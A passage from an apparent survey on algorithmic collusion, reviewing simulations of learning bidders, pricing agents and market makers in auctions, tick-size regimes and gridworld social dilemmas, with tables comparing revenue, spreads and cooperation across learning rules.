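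The gap in the first row is much smaller than the one Banchio and Skrzypacz found, and some of it may come from the spacing between allowed bids rather than from cooperation. Rawat's bids typically ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When the object is worth 1, first-price bidders can all bid 0.9, or 0.8 if there are only two of them, and none would gain by bidding more. Second-price bidders have a reason to bid 1. However, Rawat reports that changing the number of possible bids made little difference.

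In that experiment, first-price auctions lost 0.116 with own-action updates and 0.068 with counterfactual ones. They lost 0.142 with epsilon-greedy exploration but only 0.034 with Boltzmann exploration, though Rawat's abstract mistakenly reports the opposite. Extra bidders narrowed the gap between formats for Q-learners but widened it for bandit algorithms, so an auctioneer can't rely on adding bidders alone to keep bids up.

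Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the original first-price result, with revenue of 0.25. Their second-price revenue was 0.71, lower than the original 0.95 but still far above the first-price figure. First-price revenue rose to 0.95 when they set the learners' starting estimates to zero and kept exploration constant. It stayed low when they made exploration constant but kept the optimistic starting estimates, so the starting estimates seem to matter most. Lowering the discount factor or giving the two bidders different settings also raised bids.

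Bids were usually higher when a Q-learner faced another kind of algorithm. Against Exp3, the Q-learner eventually reached a Nash equilibrium. The exception was UCB, the bandit algorithm that also produced high prices in Hansen and colleagues' simulations. Revenue was only 0.28 when UCB faced the original Q-learner, and two UCB bidders also bid low against each other.

The published version, *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2026), gave three bidders new private values in every auction. Each bidder ran a separate copy of its algorithm for each possible value. The algorithms tested were epsilon-greedy, Exp3 and Thompson sampling, which picks actions by drawing from its current beliefs about their rewards. Over 10 million auctions, all three moved towards the equilibrium, and none systematically bid low.

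Bichler and colleagues also tried the original optimistic Q-learner in this setting in 2024. When bidders maximized profit, first-price revenue was 0.506, slightly above the predicted 0.496. The changing values, the third bidder or both seem to have broken up the low-bid cycle.

Bidders' values also changed every auction in two of Rawat's experiments, yet first-price revenue was still lower. Those bidders had at most a hundredth as many auctions to learn from, and some had to learn separate estimates for different past bids as well as different values. Slow learning could therefore explain part of the revenue gap, but nobody has tested this by running both designs for the same number of auctions.

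### Low revenue without cooperation

Advertisers often judge their bidding software by return on investment, which is profit divided by the amount paid. Winning an object worth 1 for 0.50 gives a profit of 0.50 and a return of 100%. Winning it for 0.25 raises the profit by half, to 0.75, but triples the return to 300%. A bidder that maximizes return will therefore accept losing more auctions in order to pay less when it wins.

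Bichler and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the reserve price is 0.05, a first-price bidder that maximizes its return bids

$$\frac{v}{1+\ln(v/0.05)}$$

for an object worth v. When v = 1, this is 0.25, whereas a bidder that maximizes profit bids 0.50. In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder do best by bidding their full value, so the auctioneer loses nothing.

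With three return-maximizing bidders, the predicted revenue is 0.34 in the first-price auction and 0.50 in the second-price one. Exp3 learners came close, at 0.35 and 0.49. The revenue difference between the two auctions shrinks as more bidders join.

Some advertising exchanges reported losing revenue after they moved to first-price auctions. Those losses could come from coupled learners, return-maximizing bidders in equilibrium or other changes in the market. Outsiders can't tell which because they can't see the bidders' values. The 2024 version of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* called collusion the exception rather than the rule. The published version drops that claim and concludes only that low first-price revenue is not proof of collusion.

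Minimum-bid feedback could help separate the two explanations. It should raise the bids of coupled learners but make little difference to bidders already in equilibrium. Google introduced the feedback at the same time as it switched to first-price auctions, so the switch doesn't isolate the feedback's effect.

### When hiding bids raises revenue

Search engines usually sell several advertising slots at once. In a generalized second-price auction, the highest bidders get the best slots, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, simulated three Q-learners competing for two slots, one that brought five clicks and one that brought two. A click was worth 3, 2 and 1 to the respective advertisers. Under the standard competitive benchmark, the search engine earns 10.

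| What the bidders use | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Own-action updates, no memory (rivals' bids hidden) | 8.76 |
| Own-action updates, memory of the last price paid | 7.79 |
| Counterfactual updates, memory of all bids (rivals' bids visible) | 7.20 |
| The same, but no weight on future rewards | 8.57 |

Hiding rivals' bids raised revenue by 22%, from 7.20 to 8.76. The minimum-bid result seems to point the other way because Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had no memory. The bidders here had memory and placed weight on the future, so they could react to one another's bids. When they placed no weight on the future, revenue was almost as high with visible bids as with hidden ones. Removing their memory had a similar effect.

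Decarolis and colleagues also ran a forced-deviation test with visible bids. They made the middle advertiser raise its bid from its usual 1.20 to 1.60 for one period. The lowest advertiser then raised its own bid, which increased the price the middle advertiser paid, and bidding returned to normal within two to five periods. As in the pricing experiments, this reaction is consistent with punishment but doesn't prove that punishment keeps the bids low.

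Revealing bids helps memoryless learners correct outdated estimates, but it can also help patient learners with memory keep bids low. An auctioneer deciding whether to reveal bids therefore needs to know how the bidders' software uses them.

### Learning prices and advertising bids together

Low advertising bids can benefit shoppers if sellers pass on the savings. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated sellers whose Q-learning algorithms chose both a product's price and a bid for a sponsored position at the top of the search results.

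When searching takes a lot of effort, many shoppers look only at the top results, so competing sellers bid a lot for the sponsored position and charge higher prices to cover the cost. The Q-learners instead learned to bid low, which cut their advertising costs, and when searching took enough effort, their prices ended up below the competitive level. They also sold more, so they earned more overall. The platform lost advertising revenue but could still gain overall through its commission on the extra sales.

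In these simulations, raising the commission increased the platform's profit, but raising the reserve price for advertisements didn't, because the learners shifted even further towards low bids.

Zhao and Berman also analysed more than 2,000 search keywords on Amazon. Heavier use of pricing algorithms was associated with lower prices where search costs were higher, as their simulations predict. But they inferred algorithm use from how sellers' prices moved together rather than observing the software, so the data don't show that learning algorithms caused the lower prices.

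## How does the size of the price step affect learned collusion?

An exchange or online market can change the tick size, the smallest permitted step between two prices, without altering the traders' software. A smaller tick lets traders undercut each other by less, which changes what undercutting earns. It also gives learners more prices to try, so they take longer to learn.

### Why undercutting can stop two ticks above cost

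Suppose two firms sell identical goods to a fixed number of customers, who buy from the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices match. Both firms charge k ticks above cost. The table gives a firm's profit per customer in the market, measured in ticks.

| Ticks above cost (k) | Match the rival (k/2) | Undercut by one tick (k − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

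When two sellers split the market at a price k ticks above cost, undercutting by one tick pays only if k − 1 > k/2, or k > 2, so prices one or two ticks above cost are static equilibria. Prices can therefore stay 20 cents above cost with a 10-cent tick, but only 2 cents above cost with a 1-cent tick. This markup is not collusion in the strict sense, because a price cut gains nothing even if the rival never responds. For the same reason, bidders in a first-price auction can stop one or two steps below the object's value.

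When two firms price exactly two ticks above cost, matching and undercutting by one tick earn the same profit, so undercutting is more profitable if the lower price attracts any extra customers. With n firms pricing k ticks above cost, undercutting is more profitable when k > n/(n − 1), so three or more firms can stay at most one tick above cost.

### Market makers who see only their own profits

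A market maker earns money by quoting prices at which it will buy or sell an asset. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, modelled market makers competing to sell one unit at a time. Each sees only its own profits. The lowest offer is the most likely to win, but random delays sometimes let a worse offer trade first. If maker i offers to sell at aᵢ above the middle of the market, its expected profit is

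$$a_i\,\frac{e^{-\mu a_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\mu a_j}},$$

where a larger μ means that price matters more in deciding who gets the order. No offer can exceed 2, because less efficient traders will sell at that price.

If two makers could choose any price, their only static equilibrium would be 2/μ. With a tick size of ϑ, any permitted offer a is an equilibrium if

$$\frac{2\vartheta}{e^{\mu\vartheta}-1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{2\vartheta}{1-e^{-\mu\vartheta}}.$$

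The limits of this range are exactly two ticks apart, as in the simpler calculation. The next table applies the formula with μ = 2, for which the equilibrium without ticks is 1.

| Tick size | Equilibrium offers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 and 1.1 |

With a tick of 1, two makers offering 2 earn 1 each, and a maker can undercut only by halving its price to 1, which earns 0.88. With a tick of 0.5, a maker can cut to 1.5 and earn 1.10. The larger tick removes the small, profitable cut, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

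A coarse tick can also happen to help investors. When μ is about 1.39, the equilibrium without a tick is 1.44. A tick of 1 again allows equilibria at 1 and 2, and market makers that settle on 1 charge less than they would without a tick.

### Which equilibrium do they learn?

Cartea and colleagues approximate the learning algorithms with differential equations, as Banchio and Mantegazza did. For two possible offers, 1 and 2, let x be the probability that a maker offers 1. For Exp3 and for Cross learning, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward it brings, the equation is

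$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[\text{profit from offering 1} - \text{profit from offering 2}\right],$$

up to a constant change of speed. Q-learning with counterfactual updates follows the same equation with an added term for exploration. So does a version of Q-learning that makes larger updates for rarely chosen actions.

The starting probabilities determine which outcome the makers reach. The set of starting points that lead to a given outcome is called its basin of attraction. The next table is for μ = 2 and two makers that start with the same probability.

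| Starting probability of offering 1 | Profit from offering 1 | Profit from offering 2 | Final offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | Both 2 |
| 30% | 0.767 | 0.772 | Both 2 |
| 35% | 0.75 | 0.73 | Both 1 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.54 | Both 1 |

The switch happens at about 31%. When the makers can also start with different probabilities, 76% of starting points lead to the lower offer. At μ = 1.39, where undercutting wins fewer extra orders, only 27% do.

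Cartea and colleagues call any equilibrium above the lowest one tacit collusion when market makers settle on it. They argue that learning itself acts as a punishment for repeated undercutting, because the rival gradually learns to lower its offers too. But at these equilibria, a maker that undercuts loses money even if its rival doesn't respond.

They also prove that these learning rules reach static equilibria, but the proof assumes that both players always receive the same payoff. That assumption fails in this market, where a maker offering 1 against a rival offering 2 earns 0.88 while the rival earns 0.24. Their calculations are better evidence for grids with many prices. They followed the equation from thousands of starting points for each of 100 combinations of tick size and μ, and every path ended at a static equilibrium. As the tick shrank, excess profit as a share of the gap between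 no-tick equilibrium profit and monopoly profit fell from 20–30% to about zero.

Under Q-learning with own-action updates, excess profit fell only from 30–40% to 20–30%, and the makers usually ended at different offers, often above the highest static equilibrium. For example, one maker could stay at 2 and earn 0.24 while its rival offered 1, although matching the rival would have earned it 0.50. The first maker kept a low estimate for offering 1 and never tried it again. These calculations ran until the estimates stopped changing, so stopping training too early can't explain the remaining excess.

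Those makers had no memory. When Cartea and colleagues let Q-learners remember both makers' last offers, the learners kept their offers above the static range even with a tick of 0.125. After a forced price cut, the makers fought a price war and then returned to their earlier offers, as in the pricing experiments. A small tick therefore limits profits at a static equilibrium but doesn't stop makers from earning more by responding to each other's past prices.

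In *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, Onger and Foscari (2026) study a more realistic form of quoting, in which makers quote both a buying and a selling price to a trader who knows the asset's true value. They prove, under a regularity condition, that learners without internal regret also approach zero-profit quotes on average as the tick shrinks to zero.

A wide spread alone is not evidence of collusion, because zero-profit quotes can be far apart. If the asset is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, makers buy at 0.25 and sell at 0.75 and make no profit, because the trader buys only when the asset is worth more than 0.50, and its average value is then 0.75. Doubling the range of possible values would double the spread.

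### Finer grids and unfinished learning

A finer price list also gives learners many more values to estimate. With n prices, a firm that remembers both firms' last prices needs n³ estimates, and each training step updates only one of them. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners at each of several grid sizes in Calvano and colleagues' market, keeping the range of prices and the two million training steps fixed.

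| Prices | Estimates per firm | Average updates per estimate | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Moraes and De Losso attribute the fall to exploration, because spreading the same number of experiments over more situations makes coordination harder. The change in static equilibria is much too small to account for the fall. On the 15-price list, the first price above Nash has an index of only 0.07, so removing that excess could explain only a small part of the 0.41 drop.

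However, the firms with fine grids may not have learned to compete either. With 200 prices, at least three quarters of the estimates never changed from their starting values. Calvano and colleagues' starting values favour a price of about 1.58, which has a price index of 0.23 to 0.24, almost exactly where the firms with 100 and 200 prices ended up. The index also varied by less than 0.003 between pairs on those grids, compared with 0.13 on the coarsest one. If Moraes and De Losso used the same starting values, their results on the finest grids probably reflect mostly those values rather than learning.

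Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices, which supports this reading because their firms trained until their strategies stopped changing. A price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of only about 0.37.

Two further experiments could separate the effects:

- **Same training per estimate.** With 50 prices, matching the 15-price average would take 74 million steps. With 200 prices, it would take 4.7 billion, and exploration would have to fade correspondingly slowly.
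- **Same prices, larger table.** Each firm could choose among 200 labels that stand for only 15 different prices, and remember labels rather than prices. The incentives would match the 15-price market, while the table would be as large as in the 200-price one. If the index still fell to about 0.23, the smaller tick could not be the cause.

At ten price changes a second, 4.7 billion steps take 15 years, so the objection in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning takes too long to matter is much stronger on a fine price grid. But if learning is that slow, customers would pay whatever price the designer's starting values favour, which may not be competitive.

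Klein's firms, which take turns setting prices, likewise ended in price cycles more often when they had more prices to choose from. These cycles were generally not equilibria, unlike the collusive equilibria that were common when firms had few prices to choose from. So having more prices available changed the pattern of high prices but did not eliminate them.

### When the choice of spreads removes the dilemma

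The gap between available prices can determine whether market makers face a dilemma. In *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021), two Q-learners choose between a low and a high spread, the amount a maker earns on an order. The maker with the lower spread wins the whole order, and makers with equal spreads split it. Undercutting therefore earns more than matching a high spread only if the low spread is more than half the high one.

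When makers can quote a spread of either 0.1 or 0.8, two makers at 0.8 earn 0.4 each and a maker that undercuts earns only 0.1, so the game is a Stag Hunt. When the choices are 0.41 and 0.8, undercutting earns 0.41, slightly more than the 0.4 from both quoting 0.8, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The makers had no memory and ignored future profits. They used Boltzmann exploration, where a lower temperature means less experimenting.

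| Spreads | Temperature | Initially favoured spread | Long-run probability of the high spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.1 | Neither | 94% |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | Neither | 100% |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | Low | 1% |
| 0.41 and 0.8 | 0.01 | Neither | 0.02% |
| 0.41 and 0.8 | 0.01 | High | 100% |

These probabilities come from estimates averaged over ten runs. In each of the two prisoner's dilemma settings, eight of the ten runs ended as shown. The third row also used a learning rate that fell faster, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the starting values.

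High spreads in the Stag Hunt are consistent with the defection finding. In the last row, each maker could gain 0.01 by undercutting, and a newcomer would do so, but makers that started out favouring the high spread almost stopped trying the low one before they discovered this.

Han also tried ten spreads from 0.1 to 1. Wider spreads attracted fewer orders, and 0.1 was the only static equilibrium. At a temperature of 0.1, the makers chose 0.3 most often, but only 17% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. This is weak evidence of cooperation, since makers that experiment this much would often choose wide spreads anyway.

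### Can exchange fees break up wide spreads?

Many exchanges use maker-taker pricing, in which they pay market makers a rebate for each share they trade and charge a fee to the investors who trade with them. The rebate adds to the profit on every order, so market makers have more reason to undercut each other to win orders. In the simple calculation, a rebate of β ticks makes undercutting profitable when k + β > 2 instead of k > 2. Even a tiny rebate would then break the tie at two ticks in favor of undercutting.

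*Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (Han, 2022) tested this with two Q-learning market makers in a richer simulated market. The makers could concentrate their orders one to four ticks from the middle of the market. They remembered the average spread but did not see each other's individual actions. The table shows the average spread plus rebate, in ticks. Investors also paid the exchange 0.05 ticks whenever there was a rebate.

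| Rebate | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 2.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | Not reported |
| 0.5 | Not reported | 1.52 |

Without a rebate, quoting mainly at two ticks was both a static equilibrium and the makers' best joint outcome. A rebate of 0.1 created a real dilemma by making undercutting profitable, yet 80% of runs with a discount factor of 0.95 still ended at two ticks. The makers in those runs passed up an immediate gain, but Han did not test whether they would have punished a deviation.

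A rebate of 0.2 ticks brought these makers' spreads down to about one tick. Spreads couldn't go lower, so any larger rebate could only raise investors' costs. More patient makers needed a larger rebate before they cut their spreads, and smaller rebates only added to investors' costs. Han therefore suggests that regulators may need to set a minimum rebate as well as the usual maximum fee. In 2005, US regulators capped the fee at 0.3 cents a share. With a one-cent tick, that is 0.3 ticks, so the cap would rule out the 0.5-tick rebate in the table.

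With no fees, four makers still averaged 1.88 ticks, but six averaged 1.06 and eight averaged 1.00. If an exchange has enough competing makers, adding rebates would only raise investors' costs. Some exchanges reverse the scheme, charging makers and paying investors. In Han's simulations, this also lowered investors' net costs and increased trading. But the makers still quoted about two ticks, so the savings came from the payment rather than from competition.

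### Choosing a tick size

A smaller price step, or tick, lowers the maximum that market makers can earn at a static equilibrium, but they take longer to reach one. In an example by Cartea and colleagues, makers that follow the Exp3 equation and post an offer every millisecond settle in about 33 minutes with a tick of 1, but need 8.5 trading days with a tick of 0.1. Investors overpay for longer during this delay if offers start high, but benefit from it if offers start below the equilibrium.

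Each further reduction in the tick also brings a smaller gain. In the table for μ = 2, cutting the tick from 1 to 0.5 lowers the highest equilibrium offer by 0.5, while cutting it from 0.25 to 0.1 lowers the offer by only 0.15. An exchange therefore has reason to choose a tick well below the competitive spread, but little reason to make it as small as possible.

Setting the tick so that spreads span a fixed number of ticks can make spreads wider. An exchange might triple its tick to turn a six-tick spread into a two-tick one, but the makers might then settle at three of the new ticks, which equal nine of the old ones. If the exchange widened the tick again to reach its target, spreads could keep growing.

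The best-known real case shows how people coordinated on a coarse price grid, but it doesn't show what learning algorithms would do on one. As Han recounts, US stocks once traded in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. This in effect doubled the price step and kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Several dealers suddenly began using odd eighths once newspapers covered the finding, and brokerage firms later paid about $900 million to settle a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing. The case gave US markets a strong push towards decimal prices.

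Later tick changes could show whether spreads follow the tick, but not why. A wide tick prevents market makers from quoting a narrower spread, whatever software they use, and public quotes don't show whether that software learns. A planned US experiment with trading fees would have helped test Han's results on rebates, but a court stopped it in 2020. To separate learned coordination from the tick's direct effect, an exchange would need to vary the tick for randomly chosen stocks and know which market makers used learning algorithms.

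## Why do pricing games end in high prices and gridworld dilemmas in defection?

Independent Q-learners in simulated markets often settle at high prices, while independent learners in gridworld dilemmas mostly defect. These experiments differ in many ways, so comparing a typical market with a typical gridworld can't show which difference matters. A few experiments change one feature at a time, and their results give the most support to the learning rule as a cause, although Q-learning alone doesn't make agents cooperate in gridworlds.

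In the table below, "tested" means researchers changed the feature while keeping the game largely the same, and "confounded" means the feature changed only together with other features.

| Feature | Typical pricing game | Typical gridworld dilemma | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What cooperation takes | One high price, repeated | Many skilled steps, such as walking to a river and cleaning it | Confounded |
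| Rival's last move | Usually in the learner's state | Visible only when the rival is in view | Tested in markets and matrix games |
| Number of players | Usually two | Two to sixteen | Tested in markets |
| Cooperating alone | A small price rise costs very little | May bring no reward at all | Untested |
| Temptation to defect | Modest compared with the gain from cooperating | Varies with the map | Confounded |
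| Length of play | One continuing game | Repeated episodes | Confounded |
| Learning rule | Q-learning with slowly fading exploration | Deep Q-learning in early work, now mostly policy gradients | Tested in markets, confounded in gridworlds |
| Score of random play | Well above the competitive level | Almost nothing in Clean Up, high in commons games | Confounded |

### Where learners start and where zero lies

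Two firms that pick prices at random in the market used by Arslan and colleagues have a profit gain of about 0.38. In Calvano and colleagues' market, where the list of prices leaves out the most extreme ones, the profit formula gives random pricing a gain of about 0.50. Learners in these markets therefore score well above zero unless they learn to undercut each other all the way down to the Nash price.

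Agents that move at random in Clean Up will rarely clean enough to grow apples. In the five-player version described in *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020), each episode starts with no apples and slightly too much waste in the water for any to grow, and more waste keeps arriving. The cleaning beam has a short range, so agents have to leave the orchard to use it (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). They have to discover cooperation, whereas firms that start with random prices are already partway to high prices.

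Pricing and gridworld studies also define zero differently. In pricing studies, a profit gain of zero is the static Nash outcome. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of gridworld tests, rescales scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, and the worst agent is often one that acts at random. If profit gain is rescaled so that random play is 0 and monopoly is 1, Calvano and colleagues' 0.85 becomes 0.70. Arslan and colleagues' agents with shuffled partners and hidden rivals averaged 0.23, which becomes −0.24 because their profits were above the competitive level but below what random prices would have earned.

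A high starting point does not explain high prices by itself. Commons games also start high, with plenty of apples, but Perolat and colleagues' agents at their worst harvested less than half as much as when they moved at random. Calvano and colleagues' firms finished far above the level of random play.

### Cooperating in small steps

Two firms can also cooperate by raising prices a little at a time, without either giving up much profit. If one firm in Calvano and colleagues' market raises its price one step above the Nash price, from 1.473 to 1.512, it loses 0.6% of its profit and its rival gains 7%. If both do so, each gains 7%.

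In the version of Clean Up used by Guo and colleagues, by contrast, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that cleans alone gets no reward to learn from. Once apples are growing, a cleaner loses the ones that others pick while it is at the river. Researchers could test how much the three-cleaner requirement matters by changing Clean Up so that a single cleaner produces a few apples.

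### Changing only the learning rule

Before adding a Q-table, Arslan and colleagues trained their language-model pricing agents by policy gradient alone, and the agents never learned to collude. The language model could have been the problem, because its internal representation didn't clearly mark when the rival had cut its price and the agent had not. So they replaced the language model with a table that represented this situation explicitly, and trained it by policy gradient.

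Policy gradient still produced no collusion at any of the 265 final test points, across 18 settings and five random seeds. To count as collusion, an outcome had to show a profit gain above 0.6, similar profits for the two firms, and a pattern of retaliation and recovery after a forced price cut. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning rule reached such outcomes on the same table and under the same test.

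Arslan and colleagues also varied how easily the language model, trained by policy gradient, could override the Q-table. The table shows the profit gain for agents that kept the same partner and could see its prices.

| What sets the price | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| The Q-table | 0.67 |
| Both, with the model overriding the table in 49% of settled cases | 0.40 |
| Both, with the model overriding the table in 79% of settled cases | 0.35 |
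| The language model alone | 0.18 |

The agents with a Q-table started at about 0.39, so profits rose clearly only when the table determined the price. The last row comes from three runs that were half as long, so its exact value is less certain.

Policy gradient agents were better at maintaining collusion than at reaching it. When Arslan and colleagues started them at a collusive equilibrium, the agents preserved it in all 80 tests where they almost always took their preferred action, but in none of the five runs where they chose more randomly. The agents in the 80 tests may have kept colluding mainly because they rarely tried anything else. The combined agents preserved the equilibrium in 28 of 30 tests while still exploring.

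This is good evidence that the learning rule matters, because the market stayed the same. But changing the rule also changed how agents explored, and the result applies only to the amount of training they received. PPO sellers in similar markets have ended up with prices anywhere from competitive to near-monopoly, so policy gradients don't always restore competition.

### Policy gradients in a dilemma with memory

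The repeated prisoner's dilemma removes most of the other differences, since cooperating takes one move and no skill. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave two learners a memory of the previous round and a discount factor of 0.96. Each learner got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners could therefore have played tit-for-tat, which supports cooperation at that discount factor.

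Learners that followed the gradient of their own long-run reward earned an average of −1.98 over 50 runs. They did as badly with exact gradients as with gradients estimated from play, so noise in the estimates did not cause the low reward. Random play earns −1.5, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. That relative starting point is about as high as the one in Calvano and colleagues' market, but these learners fell almost to mutual defection.

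Memory probably failed to help because, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, partners that start at random don't reciprocate on average, so learners cut back on cooperation before they learn to reciprocate.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports the same tendency. Its policy-gradient learners, which also had one round of memory, cooperated reliably only when cooperation was the best move whatever the partner did, in which case there was no dilemma. The paper's explanation is that always defecting is a simple policy, and that when many policies are possible, more starting points often lead to it than to conditional cooperation.

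Foerster and colleagues then changed the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, makes an agent take account of how its own policy will affect its partner's next update. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters, V₁ and V₂ their long-run rewards, and η the partner's step size, agent 1 moves in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

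A naive learner uses only the first term. One factor in the second term measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and the other measures how agent 1 can alter the direction of agent 2's learning. Pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients earned −1.06 on average and mostly played tit-for-tat.

The same change worked in a gridworld, the two-player Coin Game. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, so neither the map nor the networks ruled out cooperation. However, LOLA agents are not independent learners, because they use their partner's parameters or an estimate of them.

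### Q-learners in the same dilemma

Q-learners with one round of memory can cooperate much more often. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) gave each player its own table and kept the learning and exploration rates constant. Players never settle permanently under these conditions, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much time they spent on each pair of strategies. For some payoffs and settings, the players spent most of their time on cooperative pairs. Cooperation therefore doesn't require exploration to fade, or the shared table assumed in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

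Their explanation depends on the gap between a learner's value estimates for its two moves, because random fluctuations reverse a small gap more easily than a large one. In the pool game with g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6, and ignoring exploration, a player in permanent mutual defection values defecting only 0.2 more than cooperating. If both players use Pavlov, the smallest gap is 0.76, so mutual defection should break down more often than Pavlov does. A rule based on such comparisons predicted which simulations would be mostly cooperative, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

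Comparing these Q-learners directly with Foerster and colleagues' naive learners can be misleading because the payoffs differ. The table applies the condition for Pavlov to be an equilibrium, γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), to several games.

| Game | Discount factor needed for one round of punishment to deter defection |
|---|---|
| Pool game, g = 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Calvano and colleagues' market, two prices | 0.26 |
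| Calvano and colleagues' market, best possible undercut | 0.64 |
| Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma | 1 |
| Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma | 1 |

Pavlov therefore can't support cooperation in the last two games, where policy-gradient learners defected. The Q-learners that reached Pavlov played games with a weaker temptation to defect, so part of the apparent effect of the learning rule could come from the payoffs. To separate the two, researchers would have to run both learning rules on both kinds of payoff table. Arslan and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this problem, because both rules faced the same profits.

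### Q-learning in gridworlds

Q-learning alone is not enough to produce cooperation, as results from gridworlds show. Leibo and colleagues' deep Q-learners became aggressive in Gathering when apples were scarce. Perolat and colleagues' deep Q-learners depleted the commons before they learned to drive each other away.

| Game | Policy gradients | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory | Mostly defection | Often cooperation when temptation is weak |
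| Pricing market | Anywhere from competitive to near-monopoly prices | High prices with tables, usually lower with neural networks |
| Gridworld dilemma | Mostly defection | Aggression or depletion when resources are limited |

The bottom right cell is weaker evidence than it looks. In Deng and colleagues' markets, deep Q-learning earned lower profits than tabular Q-learning, so the gridworld agents might have defected because of their neural networks rather than the gridworld. An experiment with tabular Q-learning on a very small map would distinguish between these explanations.

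*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) already provides a suitable map. Two players start at opposite ends of a line and move one position forwards or backwards at each of 16 steps. At each step, a player gains 1 point for every position it has advanced, and the other player loses 2. Both players can see both positions, so a small table would cover every situation.

*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) tests a different learning method on a slightly larger, five-by-five grid. An agent in its defection zone gets 3 if the other agent is cooperating and nothing otherwise, while mutual cooperation gives each agent 2. Ordinary actor-critic learning was unstable, but agents trained to avoid risk both cooperated. This doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because risk aversion also changes the agents' objective. It gives them an extra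 reason not to defect, since the reward for defecting depends on whether the other agent cooperates.

### Skill, visibility, numbers and episodes

Gridworld agents' failure to cooperate doesn't seem to come from a lack of skill. In the line game, cooperating means staying near one's own end, yet the learners that the paper compared with its commitment method didn't manage it. In Clean Up, *Should I tear down this wall?* gave some agents an extra reward for each unit of waste they removed, and the groups then collected close to the maximum number of apples, so the agents could learn to clean when cleaning itself was rewarded. Skill may still affect how quickly agents learn to cooperate, and in Gathering, aggression took more skill than cooperation.

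Seeing the rival's last move affects cooperation, but not always in the same direction. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) varied whether two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma saw their partner's last move or only their own. Cooperation showed no clear relation to the strength of the dilemma when both saw their partner's move, but changed abruptly at a certain strength when at least one saw only its own. In Arslan and colleagues' market, fixed partners still earned high profits when the rival's prices were hidden, so visibility can't be the main reason that markets differ from gridworlds.

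The number of players explains at most part of the difference between pricing games and gridworlds. Adding firms lowered profits in Calvano and colleagues' market, and many gridworlds have more than two players. But naive learners also defected in the two-player Coin Game. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) also found that cooperation could emerge among many Q-learners in a larger version of the pool game, mainly where defectors outnumbered cooperators.

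Splitting play into episodes didn't prevent high prices either. In Arslan and colleagues' experiment, each episode had a 2% chance of ending after each round, and fixed partners still earned high profits. The timing of updates may matter more. Foerster and colleagues' policy-gradient agents kept their policies fixed during each episode and then learned from a batch of 4,000 parallel games, whereas a tabular Q-learner changes an estimate after every round. A large batch averages out random fluctuations, which Barfuss and Meylahn found doubled cooperation between Q-learners. No experiment described here varies only the batch size.

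### Learners that work out whom they are playing

Policy-gradient learners can also cooperate without access to their partner's parameters, which LOLA uses. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent's recurrent network carried information forward from earlier rounds, so the agent could adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights.

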